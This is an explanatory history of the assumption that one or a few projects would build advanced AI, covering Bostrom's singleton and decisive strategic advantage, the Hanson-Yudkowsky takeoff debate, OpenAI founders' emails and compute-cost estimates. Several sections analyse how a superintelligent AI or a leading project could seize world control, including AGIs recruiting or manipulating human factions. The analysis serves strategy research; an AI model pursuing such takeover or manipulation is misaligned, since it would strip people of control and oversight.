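# Origins of the assumption that only a few projects could build advanced AI

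## What "only a few projects" can mean

The few-projects assumption is the expectation that one or a handful of projects would build or control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Much of the writing on AI strategy between about 2000 and 2020 took it for granted. The writers wanted to know who would build AGI first, whether that builder would be careful, and what anybody else could do about it. These questions are easier to think about if there are few builders, because persuading or inspecting five organisations is much more feasible than doing the same with five thousand.

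The phrase "only a few projects" covers four different claims, and writers often moved between them without noticing. Distinguishing them requires three terms. A project is an organised effort under one leadership to build AGI, whether by a company, a laboratory or a state programme. Rival teams inside one company therefore count as a single project, while companies that share results but make their own decisions count separately. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. The lead is the time by which the first project is ahead of the second.

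*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the lead in some historical technology races as a few months to a few years. Whether a lead of that size is decisive depends almost entirely on the speed of the takeoff. A project with a six-month lead can finish a three-month takeoff before its nearest rival has begun one. If the takeoff lasts five years, the same lead is only a tenth of its length.

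### Who was counting, and why

Three groups produced most of the relevant texts. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its central idea, taken from the mathematician I. J. Good, was an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI that is better than its makers at designing AI designs a better one still, and so on. If such an explosion starts in one place, much depends on who is in charge there. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a meeting with sceptical outsiders, Yudkowsky had little hope of approaching some random AGI project thirty years later and giving it results that would make its system safe. He thought safety had to be built in from the start. The builder would therefore have to be a project far more worried about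 safety than any that then existed, though not necessarily one in "MIRI's basement".

At the same meeting, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the groups that had taken over work MIRI used to do, including strategy research. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the institute's director, the philosopher Bostrom, asked whether a single project would gain an advantage large enough to dominate the world completely (a "decisive strategic advantage") and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

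The founders of OpenAI approached the question as competitors. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced the laboratory in December 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles their private emails, which a lawsuit and OpenAI itself made public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that a win for DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a rival, but his remark shows what the founders feared.

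### Four versions of the assumption

The few-builders version is the claim that only a few organisations will be able to build AGI at all. Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2* contains an early, mild form of it. Altman allowed that one person working alone in a garage might build AGI, but thought the likelier builder was "a group of very smart people with a lot of resources". Many groups fit that description, so this is a much weaker claim than "only a few". Sutskever made a stronger claim in an internal update of June 2017, later published in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). He explained that until recently a big computing cluster only let its owner run more experiments, and an academic laboratory could still keep up with Google. Now engineers could join hundreds of processors to run one experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time, so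 "the minimum necessary cluster for being competitive is now 10–100x larger". The few-builders version appeared fairly late even inside OpenAI. Sixteen months before this update, Sutskever had written to Musk that top people produce the powerful ideas and that clusters play "a less important role".

In the single-winner version, any number of projects may try to build advanced AI, but the first to succeed will pull so far ahead that the rest no longer matter. Its most committed advocate was Yudkowsky, who defended it against the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, continuing an argument they had carried on in blog posts since 2008. "I expect one project to go over the threshold for intelligence," Yudkowsky said, according to the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. He compared the event to the rise of humans among the apes and thought there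 was very strong reason to expect it. Hanson thought it had only a small chance of happening, but enough of one that somebody should work on it.

In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) recorded the motion as whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. The motion did not specify how many projects would be competing. The audience favored Yudkowsky's side 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's 33 to 32 afterwards, so even a friendly audience was about evenly divided on the single-winner version of the assumption.

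In the few-controllers version, the number of builders matters little because a few governments or other bodies will end up in control anyway. Bostrom wrote that if it became common for prestigious scientists to believe superintelligence might be close, "the major intelligence agencies of the world would probably start to monitor groups" doing relevant research. Carrigan (2023) quotes this passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. By Grace's summary, Bostrom also saw ways the monitoring could fail, since authorities might not notice the research, and a small project designed from the outset to be secret would be hard to trace. The path Brockman sent Musk in July 2017 included a government project but left its date open. It ran from a non-profit to a for-profit that also made hardware, and then to "Government project (when: ??)". Yudkowsky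 thought none of this likely. When a member of the Jane Street audience asked about state secrecy, he answered that nothing happens when the government tries to develop AI, and that he was not very afraid of it.

Control can also be concentrated within a single project. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes Sutskever and Brockman telling Musk, during their 2017 negotiations, that he had shown them absolute control was extremely important to him. They were disputing how many people would command one organisation, not how many organisations could build AGI.

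The fewer-is-safer version is a different kind of claim, that the number of projects *should* be kept small. Sutskever came close to it in January 2016. A correspondent had sent Musk a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which quoted OpenAI's founders on whether one AI or many would be better ("We think probably many is good"). Sutskever replied to his colleagues that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever's reasoning was conditional, and he still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, partly because it helped recruitment. OpenAI's founders had not settled the matter among themselves. Two months later Brockman was drafting the opposite argument for a magazine's fact checker, that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check.

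### Three invented worlds

Three imaginary cases show how much the versions differ. In the first, forty projects try to build AGI and one gets so far ahead that the other thirty-nine stop mattering. In the second, only three organisations can afford to try, and they stay level throughout. In the third, forty projects try and none is far ahead, but all of them work under a licence from one state, which can halt any of them.

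| World | Few builders | Single winner | Few controllers | Fewer is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty projects, one leaps ahead | False | True | Depends on who commands the winner | Not settled |
| Three projects that stay level | True | False | Depends on whether they release their systems | Not settled |
| Forty projects under one state licence | False | False | True | Not settled |

The column on control needs the most care, because one winning project can answer to many people. The runaway winner in the first row therefore doesn't guarantee few controllers. Grace points out that a company might sell versions of its AI to a range of organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. The AI would then in some sense have taken over the world while acting on behalf of much of society. Bostrom later sketched a single "AGI Corp" that governments would help to be first and to hold a big lead.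 Its shares and votes would ideally be spread widely across the world, so a great many people would control it if those votes carried real power.

Something similar holds for the three evenly matched projects. If they keep their systems to themselves, three bodies are in control. If they publish them for anyone to run and alter, control spreads well beyond the builders. Competition pushes somewhat in that direction. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rival projects, unlike a lone project, have a strong incentive to sell better services to more people at lower prices. But buying a service gives customers much less than control of the system behind it. So none of the three predictions entails another, although a single winner or a shortage of builders would make control by a few much easier to bring about.

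The number of projects in the third world is also ambiguous, because it depends on how much the state controls. If the state only permits or forbids work through licences, there are forty projects, each with its own aims and staff. If it starts to set the research programme and move researchers around, there is one command and therefore, by the definition above, one project. Real state involvement would probably fall somewhere in between, so two observers could agree on all the facts and still count forty projects or one.

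As for the last column, facts about how many projects exist don't settle how many there should be. Two people could agree that the first world is coming, yet one might regret that it has forty entrants, because any of them could have been reckless and won, while the other regrets that thirty-nine of them couldn't keep up and restrain the leader. Forethought likewise separates prediction from recommendation. It denies that a merger of western AGI projects is inevitable, and separately guesses, with much uncertainty, that a merger would do more harm than good.

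### How writers slid from one version to another

The clearest case is the scenario Yudkowsky described at Jane Street, "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team, much like the small AGI teams of the day, finds some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and works in a basement to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows. Because only one team succeeds in this scenario, it became a standard image of AGI in very few hands.

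Yet starting a project takes few resources in this scenario. Yudkowsky told the audience that he did not think AI was a matter of throwing "warm computers" at the problem; it needed good methods and well-chosen people with the freedom to explore. If a basement is enough, thousands of groups can try, and the few-builders version is false. Hanson made the related point during the debate that lots of people have such machines in their basements, so the winner's machine must have an enormous advantage over the others. A strategist who accepts the single winner but plans around a handful of large, visible companies has dropped the assumption that a small group could build advanced AI in a basement.

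Byrnes (2025) still holds the basement view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects a new kind of AI, unlike today's language models, that a person could train on something like one gaming graphics card. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance are working from a different picture. He thinks that once the method is known, probably tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, rather than the "five giant firms" that others imagine. He nevertheless expects one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Because he expects so many potential builders, he is also pessimistic about regulation that relies on monitoring data centres.

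Summaries made it easier to slip from the claim that one project would win to the claim that only a few could enter. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases a view he had often heard, that the original paradigm of Bostrom and Yudkowsky involved "a single AI built by a single AI project". That wording fits a world with one entrant as well as a world with hundreds of entrants and one success, and a newcomer could easily assume the first. Kokotajlo himself held that a single project would have at least a 30 per cent chance of being able to take over even if progress resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. He added that a well-meaning winner might use its position to help the United Nations ban unauthorised AGI projects. In that scenario there are few builders at the end because one project has won, even if many were able to enter.

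Sutskever's January 2016 email combines several versions of the assumption in a few lines. He starts from a fast takeoff, the usual reason for expecting a single winner. He worries about someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware, which few people own. His remedy is to share less of the science, which reflects the view that fewer projects would be safer. The steps fit together, but only if all the conditions hold. If takeoff is slow, or safe AI is no harder to build than unsafe AI, the case for sharing less is much weaker, whatever the hardware costs.

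Altman's plan of June 2015 blurs a different distinction, between wide benefit and wide control. The proposed mission was to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which Altman called the distributed version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, but where it was not obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman.

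No single text established the few-projects assumption. The Jane Street debate included the idea that one project would win, but not that entry would be expensive or that a state would take over. Bostrom's book took state control seriously. By Grace's account, it left open how large the successful project would be, since a small team might finish the work using insights already published. The view that entry would be expensive became settled at OpenAI only in 2017. Yudkowsky told his audience that someone else had coined the phrase about the basement, and that he stole it because he loved it.

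## Why one project might win however many compete

The reasoning behind the single-winner version began with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, though its best-known image comes from Yudkowsky's basement story. In Good's 1965 paper, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, including machine design, sets off the explosion. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins its main text with Good's passage, which concludes that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

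Good was comparing machines with people, not one builder with another. His intelligence explosion implies a single winning project only if one also assumes that the first project's explosion is more or less over before a second project's begins, and that the others can't simply copy what the first one has. Most of the later dispute was about these two assumptions.

Bostrom called the point where this might end a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006, describes the agency at the top as having two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, an unstoppable superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people adopt and enforce on one another.

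Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology was only one of the routes he described, so this was not a forecast that one AI project will win. He also pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states to international institutions, and to the chance that people would create a singleton deliberately to avoid arms races. He set no deadline, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still expect fifty AGI projects to coexist for a century.

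### Hanson's imaginary tool company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether a single project would win. Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It keeps improving them in private, selling only a few minor patents, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

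Hanson also pointed to a real case, that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else had them. Engelbart had the right idea, a head start and skilled people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights, however early, don't get a small team very far, because a tool takes thousands of small insights to become effective, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

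Yudkowsky thought Hanson was using the wrong comparison. He argued that a takeover would require something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains, and that even farming set "too low a standard". He attributed the difference largely to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. Inventing the mouse did little to make Engelbart a better inventor, whereas an AI that is good at designing AI would use its gains directly in further design work.

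Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson argued that the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows if past wins make the next win easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards or leak information. Yudkowsky accepted all these conditions and added some of his own, but they still disagreed about how the conditions would apply to AI. Hanson thought farming and industry had not produced a single victor because information leaked much more easily than it had early in the history of life. On crucial choices, Grace quotes him saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to another. Those nine years had ended two decades earlier, well before the development of the neural networks behind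 today's systems.

Hanson noted that the best competitor's lead over the second best shrinks as the number of competitors grows. Forty serious projects would therefore probably produce a closer runner-up than four would. One of the forty could still become the single winner, but only if takeoff were fast enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

### Bostrom's steps

Bostrom assembled the argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), starting with how far ahead leaders usually are. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, the gaps between the first country and the second were very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. All six were two-country contests to build large hardware, so they are an unreliable guide to software. Bostrom thought mathematical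 discoveries might be closer to AI. His example was public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers knew about in the early 1970s and academics discovered in 1976 and 1978. The British lead of a few years had real strategic value but did not bring Britain close to world domination.

A takeoff much shorter than these gaps favours a single winner, and a much longer one does not. Bostrom also considered the case in between, where a second project starts its takeoff before the leader has finished. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Bostrom divided the year at the "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than the project's staff and the outside world put together. If it takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, the leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which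 started in month 6, is then still three months short of the crossover, so it is far behind even though the takeoff was twice as long as the lead.

A growth model in the preceding chapter illustrates the same point with numbers. An AI's rate of improvement equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. In one illustration, recalcitrance falls as the system gets more capable, and the equation becomes dI/dt = I(c + I), where I is the AI's capability and c is a constant outside effort. Bostrom set c so that outside effort alone would double capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the point where the AI's own contribution equals the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability becomes infinite at month 18, so the model must fail before then. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind,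 it is still below four times the crossover capability when the leader reaches a thousand times that level.

In the discussion under her notes, Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the one-year example, this period lasts nine of the twelve months, and it is hard to see how the leader would keep a six-month lead while relying mostly on other people's progress.

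Bostrom thought a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. A member of Grace's group asked why a government that could see so much wouldn't just copy the leader's code and run it. Another suggested that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost. Neither problem seems likely to delay a determined state for very long.

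Bostrom left open how big the winning project would be. He did not rule out even a lone hacker, if success depends on getting a few basic principles right. He also distinguished the people who build the system from the people who control whether and how they build it. A project with thousands of staff could answer to one person or to many. Scientists and engineers made the atomic bomb, for example, but the military directed them under a government that answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults.

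A project with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. The United States may have had one for some years after 1945, when it was the only nuclear power, but it did not form a singleton. Bostrom gave several reasons why a human group might hold back, such as aversion to risk or conspirators' fear that a smaller clique would turn on them next. He thought a superintelligent AI would have fewer such inhibitions. Writers who hoped a careful human group would win mostly wanted it to use its advantage to stop everyone else from building something dangerous.

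### Turning a lead into a ratio

The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given head start. If capability doubles every *d* months and the second project follows the same path as the first *L* months later, the leader is always *L/d* doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
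| Two years | 1.03 | 1.19 | 2.8 |
| One year | 1.06 | 1.41 | 8 |
| Six months | 1.12 | 2 | 64 |
| One month | 2 | 64 | 69 billion |

With a doubling time of two years, a project with a six-month lead is 19 per cent better than its rival, a gap the rival might well close with a bigger budget. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead makes the project 64 times better. The rival can fall this far behind without slowing down or making mistakes, because faster doubling means the leader makes much more progress in each month of its lead.

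The number in the bottom right corner is absurd, because the ratio only gets that large if the leader keeps doubling its capability throughout its lead. If capability doubles monthly for three months and then stalls, the leader is never more than eight times ahead, and a follower six months behind catches up completely by month nine. So for a single project to win, the takeoff has to be fast and also go a long way before it reaches a limit.

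### How large a jump a small project would need

The formula does not give the ratio at which an advantage becomes decisive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested one in a reply that Grace published with her notes in 2014. He wrote that new technologies normally spread. A small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. The group will usually sell or lease the technology, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

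A 10,000-fold increase is a little over thirteen doublings. If productivity rises in proportion to capability, a project with a six-month lead gets that far ahead of its rivals only if capability doubles about every two weeks.

However, Christiano's number depends heavily on the size of the team. By the same reckoning, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars a year needs only about a 100-fold jump, which a six-month lead would provide at a doubling time of just under a month, still very fast but much less extreme. The few-builders version therefore lends some support to the single-winner version, because if AGI takes enormous budgets, the leader is already a noticeable part of the world economy before it starts to pull away.

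A commenter on Grace's notes objected that a project needn't outproduce the world to dominate it. It could aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it get away with stealing theirs. He conceded that if AI research capacity abruptly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. But the change would have to be a surprise, which is less plausible once investors everywhere are investing in AI.

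Some members of the group doubted that economic weight was the right measure. One pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards conquered a large empire in Mexico and then another in Peru. Others answered that the Spaniards had help from disease and from many local allies. Kokotajlo, who joined the thread years later, agreed about the allies but thought this made the comparison stronger, since an AGI could recruit human factions too. This seems right about AIs that manipulate people, but it doesn't show that one of them would lead without close rivals.

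### A winner in a slow takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo tried to show that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even on Christiano's assumptions. Christiano had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that at several points in the last 300 years the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. His evidence was mostly military. He said a single ironclad could defeat whole fleets of older ships, and a fighter plane facing opponents 30 years older would be limited only by its ammunition. If history moved 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a conqueror needs would fall from 30 years to between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

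He also answered the objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use everything the others publish as well as its own secrets, so the one that keeps the most discoveries secret has the most to work with, even if it produces only a small part of the total. He did not expect leaks to speed up tenfold along with everything else, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

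Kokotajlo later decided that a central step in his argument was wrong. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows, but the second is still three seconds behind when they are on the motorway. Projects that all keep their discoveries secret are like these cars. If only a tenth of the leader's new ideas come from inside and the rest are public, it is as if a strong wind supplied nine tenths of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

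The formula above holds the lead *L* fixed while the doubling time *d* falls, but if the acceleration is mostly public, *L* falls as well. A project with a two-year lead is twice as capable as its rival when capability doubles every two years. If shared progress then speeds everything up by a factor of 24, the doubling time and the lead both drop to a month, and the project is still twice as capable. A project can reach the large numbers in the bottom row of the table only if it produces the acceleration itself and keeps it in-house.

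Kokotajlo told one commenter that the corrected argument came close to the opposite of his original conclusion. But he still thought it would probably be enough if one corporation did 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that smaller bodies such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that he was picturing a company that takes over the American government through AI-enhanced lobbying and some skulduggery, without fighting it.

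### The fast case restated

Steven Byrnes thinks the progress that companies share today is largely irrelevant, because he expects the decisive system to come from a new, brain-like kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once this kind of AI is doing anything clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which forecasts millions of person-years for the same step. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be so low that takeoff will be sharp even without an AI that improves itself. One of the new systems may become superintelligent before any are sold, which would leave no time for the selling and copying that Hanson and Christiano relied on.

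Christiano's standard reply is that people would have removed any easy bottleneck earlier, so progress should look gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove but still lets the systems look impressive in the meantime, and he can't think of one. He also doubts that intermediate stages would help, because even if mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years, a much stronger system could then arrive and outbid or crush them all.

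His whole argument depends on the premise that language models will remain useful research tools and never scale to superintelligence. He does not defend this premise in the essay, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong. He doubts that language models will discover the new method themselves, and he is not sure he would care if they did, because the danger he is writing about begins after the discovery.

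If language models can find the method, though, that would matter for the single-winner version, because every company with a good model might find it at about the same time and the first would have only a short lead. A short lead could still be enough at the fast end of Byrnes's range, where a single training run crosses the whole gap in about a week. At the slow end, a rival a few months behind would be well into its own takeoff before the leader had finished.

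## Early estimates of what AGI would cost to build

Unlike the single-winner version of the assumption, the few-builders version depends on price, because cost can't limit the number of projects if anybody can afford the hardware. From the 1970s on, people commonly estimated the price of AGI by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs, then asking when a computer that fast would exist and what it would cost.

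### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University made one of the best-known estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does and had programmed robots to do something similar. A retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 (a hundred trillion) instructions per second.

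Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips matched a general-purpose machine running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because he had no separate evidence for that efficiency.

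Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's number as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by counting signals in the brain. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second, at perhaps 5 bits per signal. Bostrom rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise. If processor speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Leading AI laboratories would have similar machines within ten more years.

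The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the human brain would take 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculated that $1,000 would buy that speed around 2023 and one cent would buy it around 2037.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
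| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | The best supercomputers between 2004 and 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 of hardware around 2023 |

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, argued in many essays that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, the price of a computer is almost no help in estimating how many people could build AGI. Kurzweil partly agreed, saying in Edge's *The Singularity* that whether the software would exist was more controversial than whether the hardware would.

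### Why cheaper chips pointed to many builders

Moravec at first expected the machine to be expensive. His 1974 plan needed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which only a very rich state could have paid for. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would fund it, so he hoped instead for a supercomputer like those in the weapons laboratories, about 20 years away. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too. Over about 25 years, his estimate of the brain's speed rose a hundredfold, while the machine he expected went from a national project to a personal computer.

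By 1998, supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already run at a few per cent of the speed Hans Moravec thought necessary to match the human brain. But he doubted that anyone would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one "ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive humans were available. He thought a human-like machine would make economic sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000, a price at which millions of people could own the hardware.

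Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts leave room for a great many projects, though neither man was mainly interested in the number. Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a transformation of human society by machine intelligence, around 2045, and that date didn't depend on any particular project. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he started from the amount of computation $1,000 would buy and the world's annual spending on computation.

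Even with prices falling this quickly, only rich organisations could afford to try at first. For the price to fall from $10 million to $1,000, performance per dollar has to double a little over 13 times, which takes about 13 years at one doubling a year and 20 years at one every 18 months. The number of builders therefore depends on how far prices have fallen when AGI arrives. There would be few if it arrives as soon as the fastest computers can run it, but there could be thousands if, as Moravec thought, it arrives only once it is cheaper than a person.

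Moravec's reason for expecting the wait is not very convincing, because he compared the machine with a single worker even though he also pointed out that robots, unlike animals, can copy what one of them has learned. Twenty million dollars is not much to pay for a program that can then run in a million robots. He expected manufacturers to train such programs on big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and copy the results into cheap machines. If a robot's computer cost $1,000, the training computer would cost roughly $1 million. A brain-based estimate in operations per second gives only the speed needed to run the finished program and leaves out the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to produce the program.

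Grace (2015) found that hardware prices roughly matched Moravec's forecasts, although her own price estimate was about three times higher. In 2015, 10^14 instructions per second would have cost about $43,000 according to his graph and about $130,000 according to her estimate. Small companies could afford either price, but none of them had AGI. Either the brain does a lot more computing than Moravec thought, or speed was not the main thing missing.

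### The turn at OpenAI

The founders of OpenAI estimated the cost from what their own experiments needed and what Google could afford. Most of the evidence is their private email. Musk's side put some of it into the court record of his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI released more in March and December 2024 to defend itself. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI had an interest in showing that its need for capital forced it to change its structure, and that Musk had agreed. The selection may therefore be one-sided, but the emails are still good evidence of what the founders told each other at the time.

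According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman initially planned in late 2015 to raise $100 million for the non-profit, and Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless. OpenAI eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

When Sutskever reported in June 2017 that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times, he was thinking partly of Dota 2, a video game that OpenAI was training an AI to play. Each experiment on the one-on-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, so OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within a month or two. Musk answered that they should find the least expensive way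 to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

A month later Sutskever set out the general argument in an email that OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep it in their heads and improve it, and if it takes less, they just use a bigger model. The available hardware therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible. He compared AI to particle physics, where no amount of cleverness helps if the accelerator is too small. He admitted that several key ideas were still missing, but he expected, based on history, that people would find them once they had enough hardware to run the right experiments in about a week.

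In this email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted to reach 5,000 as soon as possible and increase spending exponentially every year after that. He wrote that he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", but the published text does not include a calculation for that figure.

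His immediate request was much smaller, at most $12 million for the chips and another $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. That is about $2,700 for each additional GPU. At the same price, Google Brain's GPUs would have cost around $270 million, which is a lot for a charity but affordable for many large companies. Only the later sums, in the billions, would be too high for all but a handful of builders.

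Sutskever also expected deep learning hardware to get ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If the price per chip stayed the same, hardware that cost $10 billion at the start of that period would cost between $100,000 and $1 million at the end. His forecast implied that any barrier would be temporary unless the leaders kept raising their spending. To keep others behind for longer, he proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras.

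The email was a request for money, and some of its forecasts were far too confident. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also promised that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Neither happened, so there is little reason to rely much on the email's unexplained figure of $10 billion.

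In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, gave Musk a more pessimistic version of the argument. He put DeepMind's operating expenses at around $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and guessed they might have reached half a billion dollars a year by then. Google's parent company could easily pay that out of its yearly profit of about $20 billion. Karpathy strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly even sufficient, because the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s.

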